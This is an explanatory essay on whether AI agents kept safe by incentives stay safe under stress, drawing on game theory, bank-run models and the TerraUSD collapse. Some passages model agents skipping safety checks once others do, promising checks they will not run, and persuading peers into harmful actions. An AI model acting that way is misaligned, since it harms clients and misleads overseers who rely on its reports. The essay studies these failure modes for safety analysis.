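# The stability of incentive-based safety among AI agents, with evidence from stablecoin collapses

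## Safety by incentive and safety by enforcement

Under incentive-based safety, AI agents behave safely because they are rewarded more for safe conduct than for unsafe conduct, not because anything compels them to. Most of these agents are large language models (the kind of system behind chatbots) that can take actions in an environment as well as produce text. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that groups of advanced agents already had jobs ranging from trading million-dollar assets to recommending actions to commanders in battle. When many owners have agents in the same market, no single owner can dictate how all the agents behave, so rewarding good conduct is an obvious substitute. The question is how reliably agents will keep behaving safely under this arrangement when something goes wrong.

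In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hundred AI agents repair software for paying clients. Before each repair goes live, the agent should run a safety check, which costs it $5 in computing time. If the agent skips the check, one time in four the client finds out and takes away future business worth $40. Skipping therefore saves $5 but loses $10 on average, so an agent that cares only about its earnings runs the check.

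In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each participant, in which no participant can gain by changing only their own choice. A safety equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent's choice is safe, so no agent can gain by acting unsafely while the others stay safe.

That last condition matters a great deal. Suppose careless repairs cause accidents, and accidents drive clients out of the market altogether. Each agent's future business then shrinks as fewer agents run the check. If a share *s* of agents still run it, the business is worth $40 × *s*, and the expected loss from skipping is a quarter of that, or $10 × *s*. Checking pays only while $10 × *s* exceeds $5, so more than half of the agents must check. This break-even share is the compliance threshold, the share of agents that must behave safely for safety to remain each agent's best choice.

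Safe actions in this market are strategic complements, meaning they become more attractive to each agent as more of the others take them. If clients instead reacted to accidents by paying a premium to the few careful agents left, safe actions would be strategic substitutes, which become less attractive as more of the others take them, and carelessness would tend to correct itself.

### Existence, small shocks and large ones

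Three claims about such a group are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a safety equilibrium exists, which is true in the repair market. A stronger claim is that the equilibrium survives small shocks. If a faulty update makes ten agents skip their checks, the expected loss from skipping is still $9, so the other ninety keep checking and the ten have good reason to resume once someone fixes the fault.

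The strongest claim is that the agents return to safety after a large shock, and here they do not. If the same update hits sixty agents, the expected loss falls to $4. The remaining forty now do better by skipping too, and once they have all done so there is no future business left to lose. Universal carelessness is also a Nash equilibrium, and fixing the update does not undo it. (Game theory supplies general conditions for each of the three properties.)

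Stress is a shock that raises the gain from unsafe behaviour, lowers the reward for safety or weakens confidence in others. The faulty update weakens confidence. A rush of deadlines would instead raise the gain from unsafe behaviour, and if the saving rose from $5 to $8, the compliance threshold would rise from 50 agents to 80. A lapse by 30 agents, harmless before, would then be enough to make the rest stop complying. If the saving exceeded $10, there would be no safety equilibrium.

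All of this can happen even if every agent does what its owner wants throughout. Hammond and colleagues make the general point that aligning each agent with its owner does not prevent conflict if the owners' interests diverge.

Enforcement is a constraint or sanction whose force does not depend on what the agents choose to do. Under the *GENIUS Act* (2025), a U.S. law on digital currencies, a federal regulator can order an issuer to stop a violation and can seek a penalty of up to $100,000 for each day a material violation continues. The maximum penalty is the same regardless of how many other issuers obey the law.

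A fine is an incentive too, so the two kinds of safety differ in whether the penalty still deters an agent when all the others have stopped behaving. Suppose an outside body fines agents in the repair market $24 for each skipped check that comes to light. The expected fine is $6, which is more than the $5 saved by skipping, so checking pays for an agent even if the other 99 have stopped. Enforcement can still fail if the inspector never looks or the saving outgrows the fine, but it doesn't fail merely because the agents have lost confidence in one another.

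### Why stablecoins are a useful comparison

Hammond and colleagues recommend drawing lessons from efforts to regulate other systems of many interacting agents, such as financial markets. Stablecoins are a particularly close parallel. *Stablecoins* (Mahrous, Caprolu and Di Pietro, 2025) defines them as digital assets designed to keep a stable value relative to a reference asset, and puts their combined worth at over $200 billion in January 2025. The peg is the fixed price, usually one dollar, that a coin's issuer intends it to hold. Some issuers defend the peg by holding dollars in reserve. Others have tried to defend it by paying traders to correct the price, which is an unusually pure form of safety by incentive, with public prices and real money at stake.

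There are three main types of stablecoin. Dollar-backed coins are the most common, and the Dutch bank ING puts them at over 90% of all stablecoins. Their issuers, including those of Tether and USDC, hold cash or something close to it against the coins.

Coins of the second type are backed by other crypto-assets. Dai, for example, is backed by ether, the currency of the Ethereum network. Because ether's price swings, a user must lock up about $150 of ether for $100 of Dai, and the system sells the collateral if its value drops too far.

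The third type, the algorithmic stablecoin, has only a companion token behind it. TerraUSD (UST) was the largest well-known case, and its companion was LUNA. The Richmond Fed's *Why Stablecoins Fail* explains that Terra, the system that ran both tokens, promised to exchange one UST for $1 worth of LUNA, or $1 worth of LUNA for one UST, at any time.

Suppose UST slips to $0.98. A trader buys one UST for 98 cents and redeems it with Terra, which destroys the UST and creates $1 worth of new LUNA, or four tokens if LUNA trades at $0.25. The trader immediately sells the LUNA for $1 and keeps two cents, before fees. Each trade takes one UST out of circulation, and traders repeat it until the price returns to $1 and the profit is gone. If UST rises to $1.03, traders do the reverse, swapping $1 of LUNA for a new UST and selling it for $1.03.

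Terra usually kept a 2% fee, called the spread, on redemptions, so a trader who bought UST at 98 cents and redeemed it received LUNA worth 98 cents and broke even. Redeeming was then profitable only if UST fell below 98 cents. The spread also rose steeply once redemptions passed a set capacity.

Terra's designers included the spread and the capacity limit to make manipulation harder. The system used a delayed price to calculate how much LUNA to create, so a manipulator could have moved LUNA's price in a thin market and then redeemed UST at the outdated price. Both measures also encouraged traders to sell UST for other coins on ordinary exchanges, so even in quiet times the peg depended on buyers there as well as on the redemption promise.

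LUNA holders funded the traders' profit, because every redemption created new LUNA and diluted their holdings. They accepted this because growing demand for UST benefited them, as users burned LUNA to get UST. No one was obliged to trade or to keep holding. The arrangement kept UST near a dollar until May 2022, when it collapsed within days.

### Endogenous and exogenous backing

A stablecoin can be redeemable for a dollar held in a vault or for a dollar's worth of newly created LUNA. If people stop trusting the coin, the dollar keeps its value but LUNA loses value. Backing is exogenous if its value does not depend on confidence in the system it guarantees, and endogenous if it does.

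The terms come from work on stablecoins. *Stablecoins 2.0* (Klages-Mundt, Harz and colleagues, 2020) calls collateral exogenous if it has uses outside the stablecoin and endogenous if it was created to serve as collateral. The paper argues that endogenous collateral gets its value from participants' coordinated confidence. If people expect little demand for the coin, the collateral should be worth little, which gives them a further reason to expect little demand.

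Klages-Mundt and colleagues treat the distinction as a spectrum, since some coins are backed by a mix of both kinds of collateral. The U.S. GENIUS Act, which ordered a Treasury study of "endogenously collateralized" coins, defines them more narrowly, as coins that rely *solely* on another digital asset from the same originator to hold their price. A coin with mixed collateral seems to fall outside that definition, even if most of the collateral is endogenous.

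In *The four types of stablecoins*, Hafner, Henriques Pereira and colleagues (2023) simulated users, investors and issuers over 24 time steps and cut demand for the coin at the tenth. Their results for a UST-type coin are consistent with the three properties above. The coin held its peg without a shock and recovered from shocks of 20% and 30%. At the standard shock of 40% and above, it went to zero, and larger shocks made it collapse faster. Coins with exogenous backing survived, with demand settling at a lower level.

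This result has two qualifications. First, the model's demand equation makes users leave as backing falls below the value of the coins, and sets demand to zero once backing reaches a critical level, so the model partly assumes the spiral. Second, one type of coin with endogenous backing, sUSD, survived the same shock. Its users must post collateral worth about four times the coins they create, and Hafner and colleagues credit its survival to that cushion and to prompt liquidation of weak positions. This suggests that endogenous backing is dangerous when the cushion is thin.

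Little published work applies this analysis to AI safety, so extending it from stablecoins to agents is largely inference. In the repair market, an agent's future business guarantees its good conduct. That backing is endogenous because the business is worth only as much as clients' trust in the market. A stake, something of value that an agent posts and loses if it is found to have broken a rule, could be endogenous or exogenous. A stake in dollars keeps its value in a panic, while a stake in a token issued by the agents' own marketplace may be worth least when it is needed to deter misconduct. A backstop is an outside party or reserve that can support the system when its own incentives fail. American banks have backstops in deposit insurance and the central bank's emergency lending, but UST's redemption mechanism had no built-in equivalent.

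### Reflexivity

The idea that confidence in something can determine whether it survives is much older than stablecoins. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, told a parable about a sound bank in 1932 that fails because of a false rumour that it is insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms other depositors, and their withdrawals make the rumour true. This is a run, a rush to exit in which each exit gives the remaining participants more reason to leave. The investor George Soros built a wider theory on the same loop and called it reflexivity, though he credited Merton, Keynes and others with having seen it earlier. Soros (2014), in *Fallibility, reflexivity, and the human uncertainty principle*, says that participants try to understand their situation and also act on it, so their views and the facts keep changing each other. Negative feedback corrects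 errors and may settle into equilibrium, while positive feedback reinforces itself for a while. Soros confined reflexivity to situations with "thinking participants" and raised, but did not quite settle, whether a computerised trading program is one. The answer hardly matters for a run, as long as the program forecasts what others will do and acts on the forecast.

A reflexive failure is a collapse in which falling confidence weakens the safeguard, and the weaker safeguard lowers confidence further. In Merton's parable the bank was solvent, so the rumour of its insolvency was plainly false. With endogenous backing there may be no such fact to be wrong about, because the backing is worth whatever people expect it to be worth. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, the sociologist Michael Biggs (2011) accounts for such cases by including beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where a different belief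 would have created a different reality. He also reserves the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases in which some participants misread what is going on. British drivers know that they keep left because other drivers do, so their practice is a self-enforcing convention instead. A safety equilibrium among well-informed agents looks more like this convention, which is some cause for concern because agents could abandon it without anyone making a mistake.

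### What the evidence can show

Formal models and simulations can show that, under stated assumptions, a safety equilibrium exists or a run could destroy it, but they can't show that real participants behave as assumed.

Transaction records from stablecoin collapses show what people did with their own money, in some cases minute by minute, but motives are harder to recover. Biggs describes how economic historians approach the same difficulty with banks. They test whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predicted its failure, and treat a self-fulfilling panic as a plausible explanation for what those factors don't explain. However, the unexplained part also includes the effects of anything the historians failed to measure. The literature on failed stablecoins is also thin. Mahrous and colleagues classed eight of the 209 documents they reviewed as analyses of failure.

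Experiments with LLM agents can change one condition and hold the rest fixed, which is impossible with market records. Biggs argues that experiments on people tend to understate the power of belief because subjects suspect the experimenter of deceiving them. It is unclear whether this also applies to LLM agents. An experimenter can write a rumour directly into an agent's instructions, which may just as easily produce a stronger reaction than the agent would show in ordinary work.

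Records of agents in real systems describe behavior that had real consequences, but they seldom include a comparison group. They also cover only the incidents that somebody noticed and chose to publish, so counting those incidents doesn't give a failure rate.

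## Game theory of cooperation and runs

The agents in the repair market ran their checks because they would have lost future business if they had been careless. Game theorists study such arrangements as repeated games, in which the same participants face the same choice each round and can respond to what the others did in earlier rounds.

### Patience and retaliation

Suppose two agents share a computer system and face a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent can act safely or cheat by taking an unsafe shortcut at the other's expense. If both act safely, each earns 3. If only one cheats, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If both cheat, each earns 1. In a single round, an agent earns more by cheating whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to cheat, even though both would earn more if they both acted safely.

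Repetition can change the result if the agents care enough about later rounds. The discount factor, δ, measures how much they care: a payoff in the next round is worth δ times the same payoff now. Suppose each agent threatens permanent retaliation, so that it acts safely until the other cheats and then cheats forever. An agent that stays safe earns 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that cheats earns 5 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying safe is at least as good when

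δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat is credible because, once both agents are cheating, neither can gain by stopping alone. But "always cheat" is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. The condition therefore determines when safety can last, but not whether the agents will settle on it.

Stress can break the condition by raising the payoff from cheating or by shortening the expected future. If the payoff for being the only cheater rises from 5 to 9, the requirement becomes (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 0.75, and an agent with a discount factor of 0.6, which previously had good reason to stay safe, now cheats. If an agent values the next round at 0.7 of this one, but there is only a 0.7 chance that the next round happens, its effective discount factor is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just under the original requirement of 0.5. An agent that expects its owner to replace it soon is in roughly this position. A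 known final round is worse still, because nobody can retaliate after it. Both agents therefore cheat in that round, which removes the reason to behave in the round before, and so on back to the start.

Slow detection has a similar effect. If an agent can cheat for two rounds before the other notices, the requirement becomes δ² ≥ 0.5, or δ of at least about 0.71.

Permanent retaliation also works badly when accidents happen. If each agent accidentally acts unsafely in 1% of rounds and the other mistakes this for cheating, mutual safety lasts about 50 rounds on average and never returns. The agents could agree to forgive after two rounds of punishment, but this deters cheating only if δ is at least 0.62. With the temptation at 9, two rounds of punishment would not deter even the most patient agent. Permanent retaliation can therefore deter larger temptations than a short punishment can, but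 it prevents the agents from recovering after a mistake.

In this game, the chance of another round is fixed. Cooperation is much less stable when that chance depends on what the agents expect of one another.

### Bank runs

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) introduced the standard model of this problem, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) illustrates it with simple numbers. A hundred people deposit $1 each in a bank, which invests the money in projects that return $2 per dollar after two periods, but only $1 if the bank pulls out after one. Twenty-five depositors will need their money early, but no one knows in advance which ones, and the bank can't verify who is in need. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early and about $1.81 to anyone who waits.

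If only the 25 withdraw, the bank liquidates $32 of its projects to pay them. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, which gives the other 75 depositors $1.81 each, so waiting is better for them. If 50 people withdraw, those who wait still get $1.44 each. But if 60 withdraw, waiting pays only $1.16, less than the $1.28 available now, and the bank runs out of money at the 79th withdrawal. The tipping point is 56.25% of depositors. A depositor who expects more withdrawals than that should withdraw too, even if she doesn't need the money and knows that the projects are sound.

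The model therefore has two equilibria, an orderly one and a run. Diamond and Dybvig call the good one "very fragile", because anything that makes depositors expect a run will cause one, whether it is a bad earnings report, a run at another bank or even sunspots. Diamond's later account suggests that a run is harder to start. Expected withdrawals must jump from 25 to more than 56 before a patient depositor decides to withdraw, which requires nearly everyone to see the same thing and believe that the others have seen it too. A newspaper story could cause such a jump, even among readers who know that the story is wrong.

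The two descriptions are compatible because scattered private doubts do little harm to such a bank, while a public event can destroy it even if the event has no bearing on its finances. A shock is large if it greatly changes what depositors expect others to do, even if the direct losses are trivial. A UST holder in May 2022 faced much the same choice as these depositors, with LUNA in place of the bank's projects.

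The bank is useful because it pays early withdrawers more than the $1 that their share of the projects would fetch, but this also makes it fragile. If it paid them only $1, depositors would have no reason to run, but they would also gain nothing by using the bank.

In the first of two remedies that Diamond and Dybvig examine, the bank announces that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. A patient depositor then gets $1.81 by waiting no matter what the others do, so she waits, and the bank never has to carry out the threat. This is a form of enforcement, and it works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people will really need money. If that number varies, a suspension sometimes leaves people without cash they need.

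Government deposit insurance avoids this problem. A government can raise taxes after the event to honour its promise, whereas a private insurer would have to hold reserves large enough to make its promise believable. A central bank that lends at its own discretion offers weaker protection, because depositors can run if they merely doubt that it will step in. Diamond and Dybvig cite the 1930s, when the Federal Reserve lent too little. A backstop for AI agents would have the same weakness if its operator could decide case by case whether to use it.

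### The compliance threshold when information is imperfect

In a safety version of the run, let *x* be the share of agents that act safely and *c* the cost of acting safely. An agent earns 10*x* − *c* if it acts safely and 0 if it acts unsafely. It therefore earns more by acting safely when *x* is greater than *c*/10, which is the compliance threshold. In the repair market, *c* was 5, so the threshold was one half.

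For any cost *c* between 0 and 10, it is an equilibrium for all agents to act safely, and also for all of them to be careless. Even at *c* = 9, if all the agents act safely, each earns 1 and none would gain by becoming careless. A designer who checked only that a safe equilibrium existed would therefore approve the system at any cost up to 10.

That conclusion implicitly assumes that every agent knows *c* exactly, knows that the others know it, and is certain what they will do. Morris and Shin (2000) drop this assumption in *Global Games*. In a global game, a type of model that Carlsson and van Damme first studied, each participant sees the true conditions with a small private error. Morris and Shin's main example concerns investors, but multiplying its payoffs by ten turns it into the safety game. The game then has a single equilibrium, in which agents act safely if their own estimate of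 *c* is below 5, half the previous limit for universal safety, and unsafely if it is above 5.

To see why, suppose that costs above 10 are possible, so that some agents would act unsafely whatever the others did. In the most optimistic case, every agent with an estimate below 10 acts safely. An agent whose estimate is almost exactly 10 can't tell whether its error is higher or lower than the others', so it expects about half of them to have estimates above 10 and act unsafely. Acting safely would then earn it about 10 × ½ − 10 = −5, so it acts unsafely too, and so do agents with slightly lower estimates. That lowers the cutoff, and the same reasoning applies at the new one. An agent at a cutoff *k* expects to earn 5 − *k* from acting safely, so the cutoff keeps falling until it reaches 5.

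The same argument applies at the low end of the cost range. If costs below 0 are also possible, some agents will always act safely. Their neighbours can count on this, so the cutoff rises until it reaches 5.

Making the errors smaller does not restore the old result. The argument depends on how an agent's estimate ranks among the others, and an agent at the cutoff knows nothing about its rank, however small the errors are. Morris and Shin say such an agent should treat every possible share of safe agents, from none to all, as equally likely. An agent can therefore skip the long chain of reasoning about what others believe. If it estimates the cost, assumes every share is equally likely and picks the better action, it will choose as the full theory predicts. The standard term for the selected outcome, used in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, is "risk-dominant", which roughly means the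 best choice for someone with no idea what the others will do.

When the cost is between 5 and 10, then, agents abandon an arrangement that would have left them all better off. At a cost of 6, each agent forgoes a gain of 4. The change can also be abrupt. If the private errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, Morris and Shin's formula implies that about 98% of agents act safely at a cost of 4, half at 5, and about 2% at 6.

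The cutoff depends on how the benefit of safety varies with the share of safe agents. Morris and Shin's general rule is to average the payoff over every possible share, treating each as equally likely. Suppose the benefit of 10 arrives only if at least 80% of agents act safely, perhaps because a few careless ones can ruin a shared database. The chance of reaching 80% is then one in five, so the average benefit is 2 and agents act safely only at costs up to 2. With perfect information, universal safety would be an equilibrium at any cost up to 10. Systems that need nearly all agents to act safely are therefore much more fragile than an equilibrium check would suggest.

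Goldstein and Pauzner (2005), in *Demand–Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, applied this method to Diamond and Dybvig's bank. This was technically difficult because withdrawals are not always strategic complements. The incentive to run is strongest when the bank is just about to fail. After that, each extra person in the queue reduces everyone's chance of being paid, which weakens the incentive to run. Goldstein and Pauzner proved that there is still a single equilibrium, in which a run happens if economic conditions fall below a critical level.

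In Goldstein and Pauzner's model, many runs triggered by bad conditions are still panics. Over much of the range in which runs occur, depositors would have stayed if they had expected others to stay, and conditions matter mainly because they coordinate beliefs. Unlike Diamond and Dybvig's model, this one can be used to calculate how likely a run is, and the probability rises with the payment for early withdrawal. A bank that takes this into account should offer less for early withdrawal than Diamond and Dybvig's ideal contract does. By analogy, making it more profitable to leave a safety arrangement would raise the chance of a mass exit among AI agents, even at times when none are leaving.

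### Public signals

An agent who hears a public announcement learns something about the cost and also learns what everyone else has just heard. Agents who need to coordinate should therefore react to public news more strongly than its content seems to justify. Morris and Shin call the size of this extra reaction the publicity multiplier.

Morris and Shin combine the precision of public and private information in an index, γ, which rises as the public signal becomes more precise relative to the private ones. The equilibrium remains unique as long as γ is no more than 2π, or about 6.3. If an announcement puts the cost of safety at 6, solving their equation for the safety game shows that the cutoff falls from 5 to about 4.3 when γ is 1, and to about 1.7 when γ is 5. In the second case, an agent that has weighed all its evidence and puts the cost at only 3 will still act unsafely, because it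 expects most of the others to estimate a higher cost. An announcement that the cost is 4 raises the cutoff by the same amounts, to about 5.7 when γ is 1 and about 8.3 when γ is 5.

Above 6.3 there can again be more than one equilibrium. If the announcement is perfectly accurate, everyone knows the cost, and universal safety and universal carelessness are again both possible at any cost up to 10. Very accurate public information therefore makes a safety equilibrium possible at a wider range of costs, but it also makes it harder to predict whether the agents will stay in it.

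Morris and Shin cite the economist Michael Chwe's work on television advertising as evidence that people respond to publicity in this way. Chwe found that advertisers pay more per viewer to reach very large audiences if they sell products that people want partly because others have them, such as computers that share software. Morris and Shin acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, and it comes from a setting without panic.

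This matters for AI agents because much of their information may be effectively public. Agents built on one model and reading the same incident feed will tend to make the same errors. An agent with a high estimate of the cost should then expect most of the others to have a high estimate too, and the reasoning that led to a cutoff of 5 no longer applies. No source cited here analyzes this case, but such a fleet probably resembles the bank with its newspaper story more than the global game.

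Agents may not be able to coordinate just by telling one another their plans, because they can gain from misleading each other. Morris and Shin discuss two investors who can talk before they choose. Both can report honestly and reach the best outcome if neither gains from the other's investment except by investing too. But when each gains from the other's investment whether or not it invests itself, each wants to sound encouraging whatever it plans to do, and they will not be fully honest. Safety is usually like the second case. In the repair market, even a careless agent gained when the others were careful, so it had an incentive to promise checks that it would not run.

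### Harm that spreads through a fleet

The models so far treat safety as a choice that each agent makes for gain. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), written by two Federal Reserve employees in their own capacity, starts instead from the harm that agents do. It adapts the formula that banks use for expected loan losses, so that one agent's expected harm is the probability of a harmful action, times its severity, times its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. With invented numbers, a 1% monthly chance of an error that costs each affected customer $200 and reaches 500 customers gives an expected harm of $1,000 a month.

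Adding up these figures across a fleet understates the danger if the agents share a weakness. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's illustrations, each agent's separate errors cause 0.15 units of harm on average, and there is a 3% chance that a fault in their common model adds 1 unit of harm per agent. Expected harm per agent is 0.18, but the average in the worst 5% of cases is 0.75 and does not fall as the fleet grows. Without the shared fault, the separate errors would average out in a large fleet, and harm per agent in the worst cases would approach 0.15.

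Harm can also spread from agent to agent through dependencies such as shared passwords and tools. An outbreak stays small if each compromised agent compromises fewer than one other on average, but it can reach a large part of the fleet if the average is above one. At an average of two, an outbreak that takes off reaches about 80% of the fleet. Splitting the fleet into 16 isolated segments cuts that to 5%, provided the outbreak starts in only one segment.

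Isolation is harder when agents can talk to one another, because a compromised agent may persuade others to take a harmful action without breaking into anything. Nagaraj and Lee add spread by persuasion to spread through technical links. If each compromised agent compromises 0.8 others on average through technical links alone, the fleet looks safe. If persuasion adds another 0.4, the total is 1.2, and an outbreak can reach 31% of the fleet. Adding the two numbers assumes that a persuaded agent is as infectious as a hacked one, which Nagaraj and Lee treat as a cautious assumption, not an established fact.

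Contagion also weakens incentives for safety. One operator's precautions partly benefit everyone else's agents, so operators acting separately spend too little on prevention, and the shortfall grows the further harm can spread. A reward based only on an agent's own losses is therefore too small, even in calm conditions.

### Deference to peers

Nagaraj and Lee also let agents imitate each other. Each agent's harm is its own contribution plus a fraction λ of the average harm among its peers, where λ measures how much agents defer to what the others are doing. If *s* is the average harm before any imitation, the average after it is

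*h* = *s*/(1 − λ).

This is their equation with the shared fault and the agents' separate errors combined into one term, *s*. They call 1/(1 − λ) the social multiplier. Suppose 2% of actions would be harmful without imitation. At λ = 0.5, imitation adds half of 2%, then half of that, and so on, until the rate settles at 4%. At λ = 0.9, it settles at 20%. The rate rises faster as λ approaches 1, doubling from 10% to 20% between λ = 0.8 and λ = 0.9. The formula is only an approximation for rates, which can't exceed 100%, and with a 2% base it reaches that limit at λ = 0.98.

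The multiplier describes a different kind of failure from a run. As long as λ stays below one, each round of imitation is weaker than the last, so the fleet has a single equilibrium and returns to it when the original cause goes away. The repair market, by contrast, could not recover from its large shock.

Nagaraj and Lee say that steady deference raises average harm and magnifies existing shared shocks, but does not by itself create the risk of an unusually bad outcome. Deference that increases under stress can create that risk. In another example, the agents have no model, prompt or tool in common, but λ rises from 0.1 in normal times to 0.6 in the 3% of cases that are stressful. Expected harm is then 0.17, and average harm over the worst 5% of cases is 0.29. Running every agent on a different model would not help, because the agents fail together by reacting to one another. Dividing them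 into groups that face separate conditions does help, although slowly, and in a market-wide panic all the groups may face the same conditions.

The weak point in this part of the theory is the claim that deference rises under stress, which the authors call a conjecture. If the claim is false, only the simple multiplier remains. Tests with LLM agents could settle the question.

### Adversaries that prefer to wait

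The models above treat stress as something that happens to the agents, but an adversary might also cause it deliberately and choose when. Hirota (2025), in *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility*, argues that such an adversary may do better by keeping a cooperative system fragile than by breaking it at once.

Hirota's adversary receives a one-time payoff when it triggers a collapse: the gap between what the participants could have earned by cooperating and what they earn after the collapse. If cooperation is becoming more productive, the gap will be larger later, so the adversary can gain by waiting. Without intervention costs, waiting one period is better for the adversary than triggering an immediate collapse if the gap grows faster than the adversary discounts the future. An adversary with a discount factor of 0.95 will wait if it expects the gap to grow by more than about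 5.3%.

Meanwhile, the system must stay fragile enough to collapse. The participants play a prisoner's dilemma but also put some weight on each other's payoffs. They always cheat if that weight is too low and always cooperate if it is high enough. In between there can be a "fragile cooperation band", where both outcomes are equilibria and a push can move the participants from one to the other. In Hirota's worked example, triggering a collapse is worth 3.8 to the adversary now and 4.8 once the gains from cooperation have grown. If the chance of growth is three in four each period, the adversary pays 0.1 a period to keep the participants inside the band. If the chance is one in three, it doesn't pay, lets trust build up, and causes the collapse after the gains have grown, at a somewhat higher cost.

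The band is empty for some sets of payoffs, including those of the repeated game at the start of this section (5, 3, 1 and 0). Hirota also presents the adversary as an idealised type and offers no case in which someone demonstrably behaved this way. Still, the argument is a reason not to treat a long quiet period as proof that a system is robust, particularly when the value at stake is growing.

### From the models to real agents

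All of these results depend on assumed payoffs. An LLM agent may follow a safety rule because of its training even when it would gain by cheating, or break the rule by mistake when it has nothing to gain. An agent's discount factor is also unclear. Its owner could specify one in its instructions. But an agent that starts each task with no memory of earlier ones can't carry out a threat of permanent retaliation unless something else keeps a record for it.

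With Morris and Shin's shortcut, the global game requires less reasoning from the agents, but they must still respond to how they expect others to behave. Agents that ignored one another would neither start a run nor restore safety through mutual expectations.

Nagaraj and Lee describe all their parameters as illustrative and call fitting them to real deployments the central open problem. Records of total harm will not be enough to fit them, because when a fleet's agents all fail together, the cause could be a shared fault, contagion or mutual deference, and these can look the same in aggregate data. Nagaraj and Lee suggest deliberately changing the design, for example by varying which agents can message which others. If harm changes when only the messaging does, the agents' influence on one another is at least part of the cause.

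## Economic models of stablecoin pegs

The incentive that maintains a stablecoin's peg is a price, so economists can model it and calculate how large a shock the peg can withstand. For UST, that depends on how a redemption affects LUNA.

### Redemptions and the companion token

Redeeming UST created new LUNA but also cancelled a debt, so redemptions did not necessarily lower LUNA's price. In this respect UST resembled a convertible bond, which an investor can swap for shares in the company that issued it. After a swap the company has more shares but owes less, so its share price need not change.

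As an illustration, suppose a system worth $30 billion has issued $18 billion of stablecoins and 1 billion companion tokens. The tokens are worth the remaining $12 billion, or $12 each. Holders then redeem $6 billion of stablecoins for 500 million new tokens. That leaves $12 billion of stablecoins and $18 billion for 1.5 billion tokens, still $12 each. *Can Stablecoins be Stable?* (d'Avernas, Maurin and Vandeweyer, 2022) values a companion token similarly, as the value of the whole platform minus the cost of buying back its stablecoins.

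The token price does fall if the system loses value as people leave. Suppose each redeemed dollar also destroys a dollar of total value, and the system pays redeemers in new tokens at the price after that loss. In the first round, total value falls to $24 billion. The remaining stablecoins account for $12 billion and the redeemers' new tokens for $6 billion, so the original billion tokens are worth only $6 each. Two more rounds of the same size each halve the price again.

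| | Total value | Stablecoins | Tokens | Token price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $30bn | $18bn | 1bn | $12 |
| After round 1 | $24bn | $12bn | 2bn | $6 |
| After round 2 | $18bn | $6bn | 4bn | $3 |
| After round 3 | $12bn | $0 | 8bn | $1.50 |

If each redeemed dollar destroys two dollars of value, the price falls to zero in the first round. Total value falls to $18 billion, of which the remaining stablecoins account for $12 billion and the system owes the redeemers the other $6 billion.

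The outcome also depends on how quickly holders redeem. If they redeemed all $18 billion in one round, at a loss of one dollar for each dollar redeemed, the system would owe them $18 billion of tokens when the system was worth only $12 billion, and the price would again be zero. The slower sequence in the table works only because people who redeemed early, or whoever bought their tokens, absorb part of the later losses. Buyers who foresaw those losses would not have paid $6.

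*A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash* (Uhlig, 2022) argues from currency theory that if the traders who set LUNA's price care only about its expected future price, they can absorb a predictable flow of new LUNA without the price falling. Uhlig suggests that Terra's founders may have expected this. A theory of the crash therefore has to explain why the system as a whole lost value.

### Dependence on growth

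In the model of d'Avernas and colleagues, a platform's value comes from users who find its coin convenient, for example for payments, but only while it trades at exactly $1. This convenience lets the platform earn seigniorage, the profit from issuing money that people want to hold. The companion token is a claim on future seigniorage. Demand for the coin fluctuates and occasionally crashes. When it falls, the platform issues new tokens to pay for buying back surplus coins, and nobody can make token holders put in more money.

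Even if unchangeable code fixes all the platform's future actions, an unbacked coin has two equilibria. In the good one, the peg holds unless demand falls so far that buying back coins would cost more than all future seigniorage is worth. The token is then worth nothing and the peg breaks, although the coin keeps some value because demand might recover. In the other equilibrium, the coin is worthless from the start. Nobody has a reason to hold it, because a coin that doesn't trade at $1 offers no convenience and the platform pays interest in the same worthless coin.

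The good equilibrium also requires demand to grow, because income from new coins must cover the cost of defending the peg. In the model's numerical example, demand grows by 5% a year between crashes, which come about once a decade and remove 14% of demand on average, so overall growth is about 3.6% a year. With a discount rate of 6%, the platform can exist in this example only if the coin's convenience is worth at least 2.4% of its value each year. If growth unexpectedly stopped for good, the token would become worthless and the peg would fail, even if no existing user had left.

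Critics compare such coins to Ponzi schemes because of this requirement. In *Rational Ponzi Game in Algorithmic Stablecoin*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2022) ask whether a coin could roll over its debts forever without making anyone worse off. They think this unlikely for two-token designs, because both tokens fall together once holders lose confidence. Their evidence from Terra is that people who held UST through its collapse lost money, but one coin's failure does not show that every such coin must fail.

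d'Avernas and colleagues also find that a platform at risk of losing its peg must pay users more interest to compensate them for the risk. High interest can therefore be a sign of fragility, and Terra was paying about 20% a year. By analogy, if an operator has to keep raising the reward that keeps AI agents compliant, the agents may already doubt that the arrangement will last.

This model's weak point is that it treats the run on Terra as a large fall in demand from outside the model. It can be used to calculate how large a run would break the peg, but not to explain why one would start.

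### A run that takes days

In the simplest models of runs, everyone who expects a collapse leaves at once. But UST's collapse lasted several days, and LUNA's price fell by about half before most of the redemptions happened. Uhlig's model explains how forward-looking traders could produce this pattern.

In Uhlig's model, the run begins with surprise news that UST holders will keep redeeming. The run may stop at any moment, and LUNA's total value then returns to normal. If it doesn't stop, LUNA eventually becomes so cheap that Terra suspends redemptions. In a numerical example, LUNA is normally worth $30 billion, holders redeem $0.75 billion an hour, and the run has about a 5% chance of ending each hour. With those odds, it lasts 20 hours on average, so traders expect about $15 billion of redemptions, half of LUNA's normal value. LUNA's price therefore falls to about half its normal level before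 the first redemption.

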